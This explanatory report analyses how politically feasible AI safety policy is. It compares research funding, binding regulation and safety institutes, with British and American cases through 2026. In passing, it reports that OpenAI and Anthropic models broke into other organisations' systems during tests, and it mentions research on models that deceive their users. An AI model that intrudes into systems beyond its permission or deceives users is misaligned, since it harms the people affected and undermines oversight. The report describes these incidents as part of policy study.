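# Political feasibility of AI safety policy: research funding, binding regulation and new institutes

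## What makes an AI safety policy politically feasible?

AI safety policy consists of government measures to try to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. Most of these measures use one of three instruments. The first is funding for research into making AI systems safe, such as a grant for a university group to find out why a model ignores its instructions. The second is binding regulation, meaning legal duties backed by penalties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, restricts, among other things, the decisions computers may make about people without human involvement. The third is AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that study and test advanced AI, usually without power to regulate it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the most capable models but cannot order a company to withdraw one.

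Some of the harms that these policies are meant to reduce are much less certain than others. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) surveyed research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or exceed human intelligence across a wide range of mental tasks. The technical problems they listed include giving a system the right goals, making sure it keeps them, ensuring that people can correct it after a design mistake, and protecting it from attackers. A system that fails in these ways, or that people misuse, could help to manipulate the public, change how wars are fought, shift power between groups or, at worst, threaten human survival. Everitt and his colleagues found little consensus on when AGI would arrive or what would follow. They argued for precautions anyway, just as a city may require earthquake-safe buildings even where an earthquake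 is unlikely.

Research funding helps with problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Regulation is aimed more at developers who skip a known precaution to save time or money. An institute mainly helps a government learn what AI systems can do. A government worried about all three problems might want all three policies, but whether it gets them depends on politics as well as merit.

### Possible, likely and worth doing

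Political feasibility is the chance that a government adopts a policy and keeps it, given who must agree to it, the time available and the effort supporters put in. Everyday use of the term is looser, which Majone (1975) objected to in *On the notion of political feasibility*. He defined a proposal as feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints, and held that an analyst who calls one infeasible should be ready to name the constraint it breaks. He sorted political constraints into three groups: limits on political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its benefits and costs, and limits that institutions impose.

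A bill that would require developers to test their models before release could be politically infeasible for different reasons, and each calls for a different response from its supporters. If the leaders who back it have used up their influence on a tax bill, supporters would need to wait. If its whole cost falls on a few firms that legislators do not want to burden, supporters would need to redraft it. If a second chamber has to pass it and will not, they would need to win over that chamber.

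Under Majone's definition, a policy is either feasible or not, but the feasibility of most AI policies is a matter of degree. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about, then propose a categorical test and a comparative one. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, restates the constraints behind each test. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motives, make it less likely, but people can overcome them. For example, a parliament cannot change whether developers tested last year's models before releasing them, but it can require tests of next year's models, and the only question there is how likely it is to do so.

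In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) argues that feasibility is more useful for ranking options by likelihood than for ruling them out. Her yes-or-no test is very permissive, since an outcome is feasible if some person or organised group has an available action with a probability above zero of bringing it about. Nearly every AI policy under discussion would pass. She also argues that feasibility depends on who is acting and changes with time. Someone who speaks no Portuguese cannot speak it today but can enrol in a class. Similarly, a government without engineers who understand AI models cannot enforce a testing law this year, but it can begin hiring.

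The philosopher David Wiens disputes the line between hard and soft constraints. In Silva's account of the objection, money, motivation and institutional capacity are all finite, there are only so many ways to get more of them, and a group cannot use the same resources for two causes. Two reforms may therefore each be achievable, but not both together. Silva answers that what matters is the resources each agent has. A small group of volunteers may have to choose between electoral reform and health reform, while a US senator who wants a health bill to pass has only to vote for it. This reply preserves the distinction, but in practice reforms still compete for resources, as Wiens argues. Even a legislature with the votes for an AI bill has limited time to debate and pass it, and that time is one of the scarce political resources in Majone's first group.

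Silva's senator example also shows how the philosophical concept of feasibility differs from the practical one. In the philosophers' account, an agent's own unwillingness does not count as a constraint, and neither does the risk that the senator will lose the next election. Lawford-Smith says that distinctively political constraints are not her subject. But anyone estimating whether an AI law will pass has to take every legislator's motives into account.

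Feasibility is also separate from desirability. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes will rot unless somebody picks them, where the only available pickers live several countries away. Flying them in is feasible, and it may still not be worth the cost. Effectiveness is a further matter again, since a government can adopt a policy with ease and see no effect on risk. Everitt and colleagues cite a warning by the researcher Seth Baum that regulation might backfire by prompting AI researchers to look for ways around it. If he is right, that counts against the effect of regulation and leaves its chances of passage where they were. (How to estimate those chances, and how to weigh them against effect, is a subject of its own.)

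### The Overton window

The best-known model of political feasibility is the Overton window. Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. According to Lehman (2009), a colleague who later became the centre's president, Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue along a line from less free to more free. He drew the line vertically so that nobody would mistake it for the political left and right. At any one time, only a group of neighbouring policies on the line is politically acceptable. After Overton died in 2003, Lehman built a presentation around the idea, and he and his colleagues named it after Overton.

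The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without serious political damage. It can shift, widen or narrow. Lehman held that politicians seldom move it themselves and that policy changes last, after society and then politics. The centre gives the example of Prohibition, when US federal law banned the sale of alcohol, which virtually no politician would propose today. The centre also says it uses the idea to promote its own policies, so the model came from people with a practical interest in the claim that patient persuasion by think tanks changes what is politically possible. The claim may still be right, but neither page offers a test of it.

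By this definition the window describes political cost, which Majone warned analysts not to confuse with feasibility. Lehman's own example shows the difference, because the window was a fair guide to a bill's political cost but a poor guide to whether it would pass. In November 2009, he used the window to explain why key members of Congress were reluctant to support a large federal health care bill that the public seemed to dislike. Congress passed the bill four months later, and the Democrats, who had backed it, lost their majority in the House of Representatives that autumn.

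The opposite case, in which a proposal is widely accepted but cannot pass, is more common and matters more for AI. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter in the textbook *The Political Analyst's Toolkit*, describes background checks for people who buy guns at gun shows. In several polls, about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured stronger checks, so the proposal was well inside the window, but Congress defeated it several times. The chapter attributes this to the National Rifle Association, which could reward its friends with campaign money and punish its opponents with its members' votes. A proposal to license the developers of frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time) could likewise become respectable at hearings and in newspapers and still be unable to pass a legislature.

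### From attention to a decision

John Kingdon's 1984 theory of agendas explains part of the gap between discussion and law. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe three streams that run largely independently of one another. The problem stream holds the issues that compete for policymakers' attention, the policy stream holds proposed solutions, and the politics stream holds elections, interest-group campaigns and the public mood. Occasionally a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide for a short period, called a policy window. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs spend time and money on joining the three streams, usually by presenting a solution they already favour as the answer to a problem that has just become visible. For AI, a serious accident might supply the problem and a change of government might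 supply the favourable mood, but legislators would still need a draft bill to act on.

An accident alone may not be enough to open a policy window. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews the research since Kingdon and cites Thomas Birkland's finding that the effect of a crisis depends on the field in which it happens. It matters whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. Signé also reports a study by Schiff (2024) of public attention to AI on social media and the agenda of the US Congress. Public attention preceded attention in Congress only where people discussed the economic side of AI. Discussion of its ethics had no such influence, even though policymakers were themselves paying more attention to ethics. This result is discouraging for campaigners who argue mainly from moral concern, although a single study of social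 media cannot settle how legislators respond to fears of catastrophe.

Kingdon's framework began as a theory of how issues reach the agenda, and it did not explain why so many go no further. Signé describes a later version by Herweg and colleagues that divides the process in two. In the agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together. In the decision window, supporters have to get the proposal adopted, and party numbers and veto power matter. A proposal can therefore succeed in the agenda window and still fail in the decision window. The framework calls for some caution, because one can almost always find a "window" in hindsight. DeLeo and colleagues quote a review of more than 300 articles which found that researchers share Kingdon's vocabulary but not definitions of its terms.

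In his 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis defined veto players as the individual or collective actors who must agree before the status quo can change. Some are institutional, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, and others are partisan, such as the parties in a governing coalition. An ordinary US federal law needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override a presidential veto. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or as their ideologies move further apart.

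Veto players, the actors whose agreement is needed to change a policy, can block repeal as well as adoption. A minister who can create an AI safety institute by executive decision needs few people's agreement, and a successor can close it just as easily. An institute established by legislation takes longer to set up and is harder to remove. Binding regulation usually needs the agreement of every veto player, and so does its repeal. Research funding tends to fall in between, since a legislature normally has to approve the spending but can let it lapse by not renewing it. Political feasibility includes keeping a policy as well as adopting it, so the instrument that is quickest to adopt may not be the most feasible over ten years.

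### Who gains, who pays and who organises

A useful starting point for working out what veto players will want, as well as how many there are, is a classification that the political scientist James Q. Wilson first explored in *Political Organizations* and developed in the closing chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Wilson asked whether a policy's benefits are spread over many people or concentrated on a few, and whether its costs are. People with a large stake have reason to organise, while people who each stand to gain or lose a few pounds mostly do not. The answers to the two questions give four kinds of politics. Wilson wrote before AI policy existed, so the positions of AI instruments in the table below are inferred from who gains and who bears the costs.

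| | Costs spread over many | Costs concentrated on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread over many** | Majoritarian politics: an AI safety institute that tests models by agreement with their developers | Entrepreneurial politics: binding safety rules for developers of frontier models |
| **Benefits concentrated on a few** | Client politics: grants for AI safety research | Interest-group politics: AI rules that favour one group of firms over another |

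Research funding benefits a small, identifiable group of universities and laboratories. Taxpayers bear the cost, but it is so small per household that they are unlikely to campaign against it. The likely opponents are rivals for the same money, such as other branches of science, and politicians who want to cut public spending in general. They might shrink or delay a programme, but few of them have a reason to fight AI safety research in particular.

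Binding regulation is the hardest of the three policies to pass. Its costs fall on a handful of developers for whom a delayed release or a compulsory test may be very expensive, so those companies, their investors and their trade associations will probably organise against it. Businesses that build products on the same models may join them. The members of the public whom regulation would protect from harm can't know who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes the same point about the future victims of gun violence. It also reports that of the 13,776 organised interests in a 2006 directory of Washington representatives, 36% were corporations and 4% were public-interest groups. Such rules tend to need a political entrepreneur, somebody who finds it worthwhile to organise people who would not organise themselves. They can also pass when politicians expect angry voters to trace the harm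 back to them and punish them at the next election.

An AI safety institute falls between research funding and binding regulation as long as its testing remains voluntary. It costs little by the standards of a national budget, the whole public shares whatever safety it produces, and developers can limit what they hand over. Few groups have a strong reason to oppose it or to defend it, and the lack of defenders leaves it vulnerable when a new government looks for savings or wants to mark a change of direction. If a legislature gave the institute power to block the release of a model, the costs would be concentrated on developers, and the institute would face the same opponents as binding regulation.

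These placements are only a first approximation. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, which sets out Wilson's table for students of policy, warns that it is not a robust theory for predicting outcomes. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* drops Wilson's axes because politics partly determines how costs and benefits are distributed, and it looks instead at which sides have organised. This criticism is fair for AI, where the drafters of a law can decide who pays. If a law applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold), most software firms lose their reason to oppose it. A large developer that already runs the required tests might even support the law, because without it the developer would have to compete with rivals that don't run them. Entrepreneurial politics would then become a contest between organised groups. Wilson's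 table is therefore most useful for working out who will oppose a particular draft, and it has to be reapplied whenever the draft changes.

### The position in 2018

The May 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues provides a baseline for measuring how far the range of policy has moved. They wrote that one could say "public policy on AGI does not exist", meaning that governments seldom separated the risks of very capable systems from AI policy in general, which consisted mostly of financial incentives and early work on ethical and legal questions.

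Precursors to all three instruments already existed, but they served other purposes. EU bodies and their industry partners had committed more than €3 billion to AI and robotics research and development, to advance the technology rather than make it safe. The GDPR included an article on automated decisions, which the paper classed as experimental regulation. Britain had established a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Proposals for stronger measures appeared mainly in academic papers. Some researchers called for a global regulatory body, while others feared that regulation would reduce the gains from AI and recommended more public funding for safety research instead.

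The review also records that the Obama administration began consultations towards a federal framework for AI, which the Trump administration abandoned to concentrate on military AI and cybersecurity. The earlier work had not become law, so ending it did not require a vote in Congress. Since then, the EU has placed legal duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, and several governments have opened institutes to test frontier models. Neither step appeared in the review's 2018 account of what governments were doing.

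## Is research funding the easiest instrument to adopt?

Research funding is usually the easiest of the three instruments to start, because a government can fit a small safety programme into an existing budget and agency. Keeping the programme going is harder. Officials in the United States and Britain have set up safety research programmes within months, but they have also been able to let them lapse or change their direction without asking a legislature.

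The usual economic case for publicly funding safety research is that each developer has a reason to leave the work to others. A developer that pays for an expensive study of why models deceive their users bears the whole cost, while its rivals can use the results for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied for this reason, and calls public grants essential. The paper also suggests requiring developers to insure themselves through a shared insurer that pays for safety research on behalf of them all. That might raise more money than grants do, but it would need a new law that imposes costs on developers, so it would face the same opponents as binding regulation.

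### From a budget to a grant

In the United States, federal research funding starts with an appropriation, an act of Congress that allows an agency to spend a certain amount. Anyone who can block a safety law can also block an appropriation. But Congress has to pass appropriations every year to keep the government running, and it votes on them in packages that cover many agencies. Supporters of AI safety research can therefore get funding without winning a vote on AI safety, if an agency with money decides to spend some of it on the subject.

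The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across most of the sciences, made that decision in 2023. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), sets out the remaining steps. Researchers send in a plan and a budget. An NSF programme officer reads each proposal, usually along with three to ten outside experts, and recommends to a division director which ones to fund. A grants officer, who is the only person able to commit federal money, then reviews the business side and signs the award. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months.

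If any of these officials turns a proposal down, the money normally goes to a different project, whereas a bill that one chamber of Congress turns down does not become law. This is the main reason grants need fewer agreements than regulation does, and it is independent of the weak opposition that Wilson's table predicts.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

NSF wanted research on systems that use machine learning and stay safe in conditions their designers never tested. It planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine grants a year, "subject to the availability of funds". Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger projects, which had to include experiments on a real system, could receive up to $1.5 million over four years.

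Open Philanthropy, a private US grant-making organisation, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. The gift probably made the programme easier to start, since NSF did not have to take the full sum from other fields. It also created a risk that a donor would steer public research, so NSF kept the award decisions to itself. Open Philanthropy and its partner, the Good Ventures foundation, could observe the review and read the reviewers' unsigned comments, but their employees could not take part in any proposal.

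The first grants followed within ten months of the call. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), published that December, described two that involved the University of Pennsylvania. A Princeton team set out to build a system that monitors self-driving cars and home robots and intervenes when they become unsafe. Researchers at Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, received funding to work on power systems, and researchers at Harvard to work on mathematical guarantees for generative AI such as ChatGPT.

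NSF made further grants after the second deadline, in January 2024. One, listed on CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, runs from October 2024 to September 2027. In February 2025, the grant holders met at the University of Pennsylvania for a workshop that, according to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, was meant to broaden the programme's scope. NSF has since archived the programme. Existing grants can run to their end dates, but researchers can no longer apply. Nobody had to cancel the programme to close it to new applicants, because the call had listed only two deadlines.

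Federal money for related research has since returned in another form. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a technology programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control systems (which prevent a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA (2026), the US military's advanced research agency, quotes that line as the origin of AI Forge, the programme it developed with NSF. Funding is $750,000 to $3 million per project, according to Granted, a commercial site for grant applicants. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* reported 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

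AI Forge overlaps with the earlier programme but has a different justification. In 2023, NSF ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. That research is now one of AI Forge's three main topics, and NSF's *AI Forge* presents the whole programme as a contribution to national security. This suggests that safety research can find support under governments with quite different priorities, although its supporters may have to accept a new rationale for it.

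### Two British programmes

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems act as people intend. It launched in July 2025 with about £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Under the timetable in the institute's *How to apply*, researchers had six weeks to apply and the institute had one week to sift the applications.

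More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and that new partners had raised total funding to £27 million by February 2026. One recipient was LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is developing an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Another was a group led by economists at Yale and MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives to controlling AI.

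The funders include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, several philanthropies, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Canada's role shows that a government can fund research without making many decisions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, joined a competition that British officials had designed and would run, and CIFAR advertised it to researchers. A government that joins another country's competition doesn't have to write its own call for proposals or recruit reviewers, though it presumably has less say over which projects get funding.

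The programme's future became uncertain. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By mid-August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* told applicants that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. On 24 October, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury described this as money for testing, research and technical standards, so it is unclear how much of it will reach outside researchers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The incidents had put governments under pressure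 to regulate, and the Chancellor could offer spending within weeks.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has a larger programme called *Safeguarded AI*. It has £59 million to develop mathematical proofs that software and control systems produced by AI are correct and fail safely. ARIA originally planned to build the tools for such proofs, train specialised AI to use them, and then test the results on physical systems such as energy grids. It has funded teams at Oxford, Edinburgh and University College London, among others.

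In June 2025, ARIA advertised for a single team to lead the next phase of the specialised AI work. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the budget as £18 million. ARIA never chose a team. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the same abilities anyway. When he told two colleagues that he would most likely select nobody, one of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call.

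A handful of people therefore ended an £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. This may well have been the right decision, since companies were about to produce what the money would have bought, and a legislature would have needed far longer to correct a requirement written into law. But when four people can redirect a programme this easily, they or their successors can also do so for bad reasons. ARIA later dropped a planned call for uses in physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of the theory teams as active and others as closed, and new funding was open for cybersecurity.

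### How large are these sums?

Government budgets for AI safety research are small compared with what governments spend on using AI. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which relays a report by Science News, puts the US Department of Energy's spending in the first year of its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research, at $434 million. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had a planned budget of $10 million a year, about a fortieth of that. The comparison is only rough, because the programmes ran in different years and neither accounts for all public spending in its field.

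Companies also work on a much larger scale. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That amount is more than seven times the Alignment Project's entire fund. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but the gap is still wide.

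*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed far higher spending, calling on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The programmes described above (Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI) each received a fixed sum, which does not grow when the government spends more on other AI research. A government that spent $434 million on other AI research would have to spend another $217 million on safety to bring it to a third of the total.

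*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives some idea of what the proposal would mean for companies. It cites estimates that research and development took about half of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025 and about 60% of Anthropic's. A third of those amounts would be about a sixth of OpenAI's total spending on computing and a fifth of Anthropic's. The paper also argues that, where research already takes most of a developer's computing, any extra for safety should come from slowing work on capabilities (what models can do) rather than from computing that serves paying customers. Developers that fear falling behind rivals have a reason to resist that.

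The one-third proposal is therefore two policies with different prospects. A public funder could adopt the one-third share through its ordinary budget, and the main losers would be other AI researchers. If a government required companies to meet the share, it would become binding regulation, and somebody would have to define safety research in law and audit the companies' accounts.

### Objections to relying on research funding

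The most obvious weakness of research funding is that it can stop, for instance when a legislature cuts the whole science budget. Long grants and multiple funders reduce this risk. The NSF grant that runs until September 2027 has outlasted the funding call it came from, and the Alignment Project nearly doubled its fund by bringing in new partners. These protections help projects that already have money more than they help future applicants.

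Bringing in partners also risks a conflict of interest when they are the companies whose products the researchers study. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Transformer notes that OpenAI board member Zico Kolter sits on the project's advisory board. The AI Security Institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, which should limit a donor's influence over individual grants. But a researcher who hopes for a second grant might still hesitate to embarrass a funder.

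Researchers may also describe whatever they were already doing as safety work. NSF anticipated this and excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance. It also returned proposals unread if they lacked a separate safety plan. Such rules can keep out work that has little to do with safety, but they cannot settle which dangers matter most. Most of the 11 projects in NSF's first announcement concern vehicles, robots, power systems or machine learning in general, and only two are clearly about generative AI. This is real safety research, but a legislator who voted for money to prevent a catastrophe caused by frontier models might be disappointed. ARIA's move into cybersecurity raises a similar question. Dalrymple argues that more people will be able to mount sophisticated cyberattacks as AI improves, so securing power grids and water systems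 is part of protecting the public from AI.

The field may also have too few capable researchers to use much more money. The Alignment Project funded only about 7% of its applicants, but this is weak evidence of a great deal of unused talent, because the institute had rejected seven in eight applications before the final stage, partly on relevance and the ability of the team. Another 41 shortlisted projects received nothing, and funding them all at the average grant of about £450,000 would have cost roughly £18 million. The field could probably have used that much more straight away, but not ten times as much at the same standard. Using larger budgets would require training new researchers or attracting them from other subjects, as the Alignment Project has begun to do with economists and mathematicians, and this takes years.

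The hardest objection to answer is that safety research can make AI more capable. One Alignment Project grant went to Stanford researchers who want to make model training more predictable and will also test whether their method speeds up training and improves performance. ARIA plans to release its proof tools to everyone, and Dalrymple expects frontier developers to train their models on them. He calls this a "win-win", because models that are better at proofs will make the safety tools more useful, and because a proof is harder for a model to fake than an ordinary software test. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would see the same result as harmful. The best reply is probably that a £1 million grant is unlikely to change the pace much, because developers spend far more on their own research. That reply would be weaker if public funding grew to the level that Bengio and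 colleagues want, and funders would then need to screen projects more strictly.

Most of the evidence so far on what the grants have achieved concerns activity rather than safer systems. One ARIA team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists participants from universities across the United States and from NASA and IBM, which is some sign of the research community NSF had hoped to create. NSF requires a public report on outcomes within 120 days of a grant's end, so the report on the grant that finishes in September 2027 is not due until January 2028. NSF would count the programme a success if developers could explain why their systems were safe to use in unpredictable conditions and support the explanation with rigorous evidence,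 which is a much higher standard than a list of publications.

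## Why did governments set up AI safety institutes so quickly, and do they last?

Governments set up AI safety institutes quickly because a prime minister or a single department could usually create one alone, on a small budget and without imposing new duties on AI companies. The institutes have lasted. The first two, in Britain and the United States, opened in November 2023, and both have survived a change of governing party. But politicians have renamed and moved them and changed their missions, and in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the American institute from publishing its assessments of models.

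### From taskforce to institute in Britain

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which it soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October, Sunak announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI safety institute. It opened a week later, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government could move this fast because the taskforce already had money and a leader, and making the temporary team a lasting one did not require a new law. The taskforce's leader, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on to run the institute.

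Sunak said AI companies could not "mark their own homework", but he gave the institute no power to demand their models. In April 2024, many companies had still not shared their most advanced models with the institute before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said many were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common testing procedures.

By February 2026, the institute had agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. It had also found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launching the model. Companies probably cooperate without a legal duty mainly because the institute finds faults they would rather learn about early, and because they still decide what to do about those faults.

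The institute's funding has also grown. The government allotted it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* on the Greek news site Reporter.gr. The Treasury announced a further £120 million in October 2026.

Until July 2026, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, abolished the department and moved the institute into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute already had close ties to the prime minister's office. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identifies Jade Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

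### Who decides what Britain can test

In September 2026, the institute lost some of its access to new models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had been able to use the model, but that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give the institute new models until American authorities had tested them.

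Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for a reversal and announced on 12 October that he had secured one. By then the institute had resumed testing, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit carried the Bloomberg story as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

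More money would not have prevented this episode, because the institute was the best-funded body of its kind throughout. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, so that the institute would not have to rely on goodwill. But a developer could release its models later in Britain, and the US government could still tell American companies not to comply.

### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

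No British law sets safety duties specifically for frontier model developers. Conservative ministers were reluctant to legislate early because they thought a law might slow the industry's growth and soon become outdated. Labour, which replaced them in 2024, promised comprehensive AI legislation. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, no bill appeared under Keir Starmer, and none had appeared under Burnham by the autumn of 2026.

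Since 2024 the main obstacle has been the Labour government's own reluctance, and veto players explain little of this delay. Labour has a majority in the House of Commons, so it can pass most of what it wants, and the House of Lords can usually only slow it down.

The government had at least two likely reasons to hesitate. It wanted a role in AI that set it apart from the EU, which had chosen to regulate, and the institute provided one. It also depended on American companies and the White House for access to models, and most of the developers that a frontier AI law would bind are American. President Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A minister lobbying Washington for access in September had good reason not to announce a frontier AI law that month.

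Pressure for a law grew after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the country's security, such as preventing the authorities from performing their functions. It is a private member's bill, which comes from an individual MP rather than the government, and few such bills become law.

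The government's plans are more modest. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in his October speech, and promised to look at ways of reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

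On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the only bill he promised to pass is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties would help a hospital attacked by an AI agent, but they would not require the developer to test the agent before release.

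### The American institute

The American institute also began with an executive decision. President Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and within days the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress has funded the institute since then, but no law establishes it or defines its job. It received $10 million in 2024, and when the Biden administration asked for more, congressional appropriators responded with cuts.

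Trump repealed Biden's order after returning to office in January 2025. The institute survived, although the new administration cancelled plans for its staff to attend an international AI summit in Paris. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and criticised the use of national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Its main tasks stayed much the same, as FedScoop reported at the time in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The Commerce Department also gave it the new task of defending American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

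The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Other staff have left too, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

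CAISI has also had little say in the decisions its tests should inform. In 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of that department, appears to have tested the technology only days earlier. But Transformer found that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

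In late September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order applies the new term to the same technologies. In October, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By early November, its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press.

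### Attempts to put the centre into law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, is the leading advocate of establishing the centre in law. At a hearing in January 2026, he argued that it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency, and that evaluating AI models required a long-term mission. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, supported him but wanted the centre to concentrate on technical standards. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports both men's remarks.

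In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte called insufficient. He proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the lower figure to a $20 million ceiling that House appropriators had imposed. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

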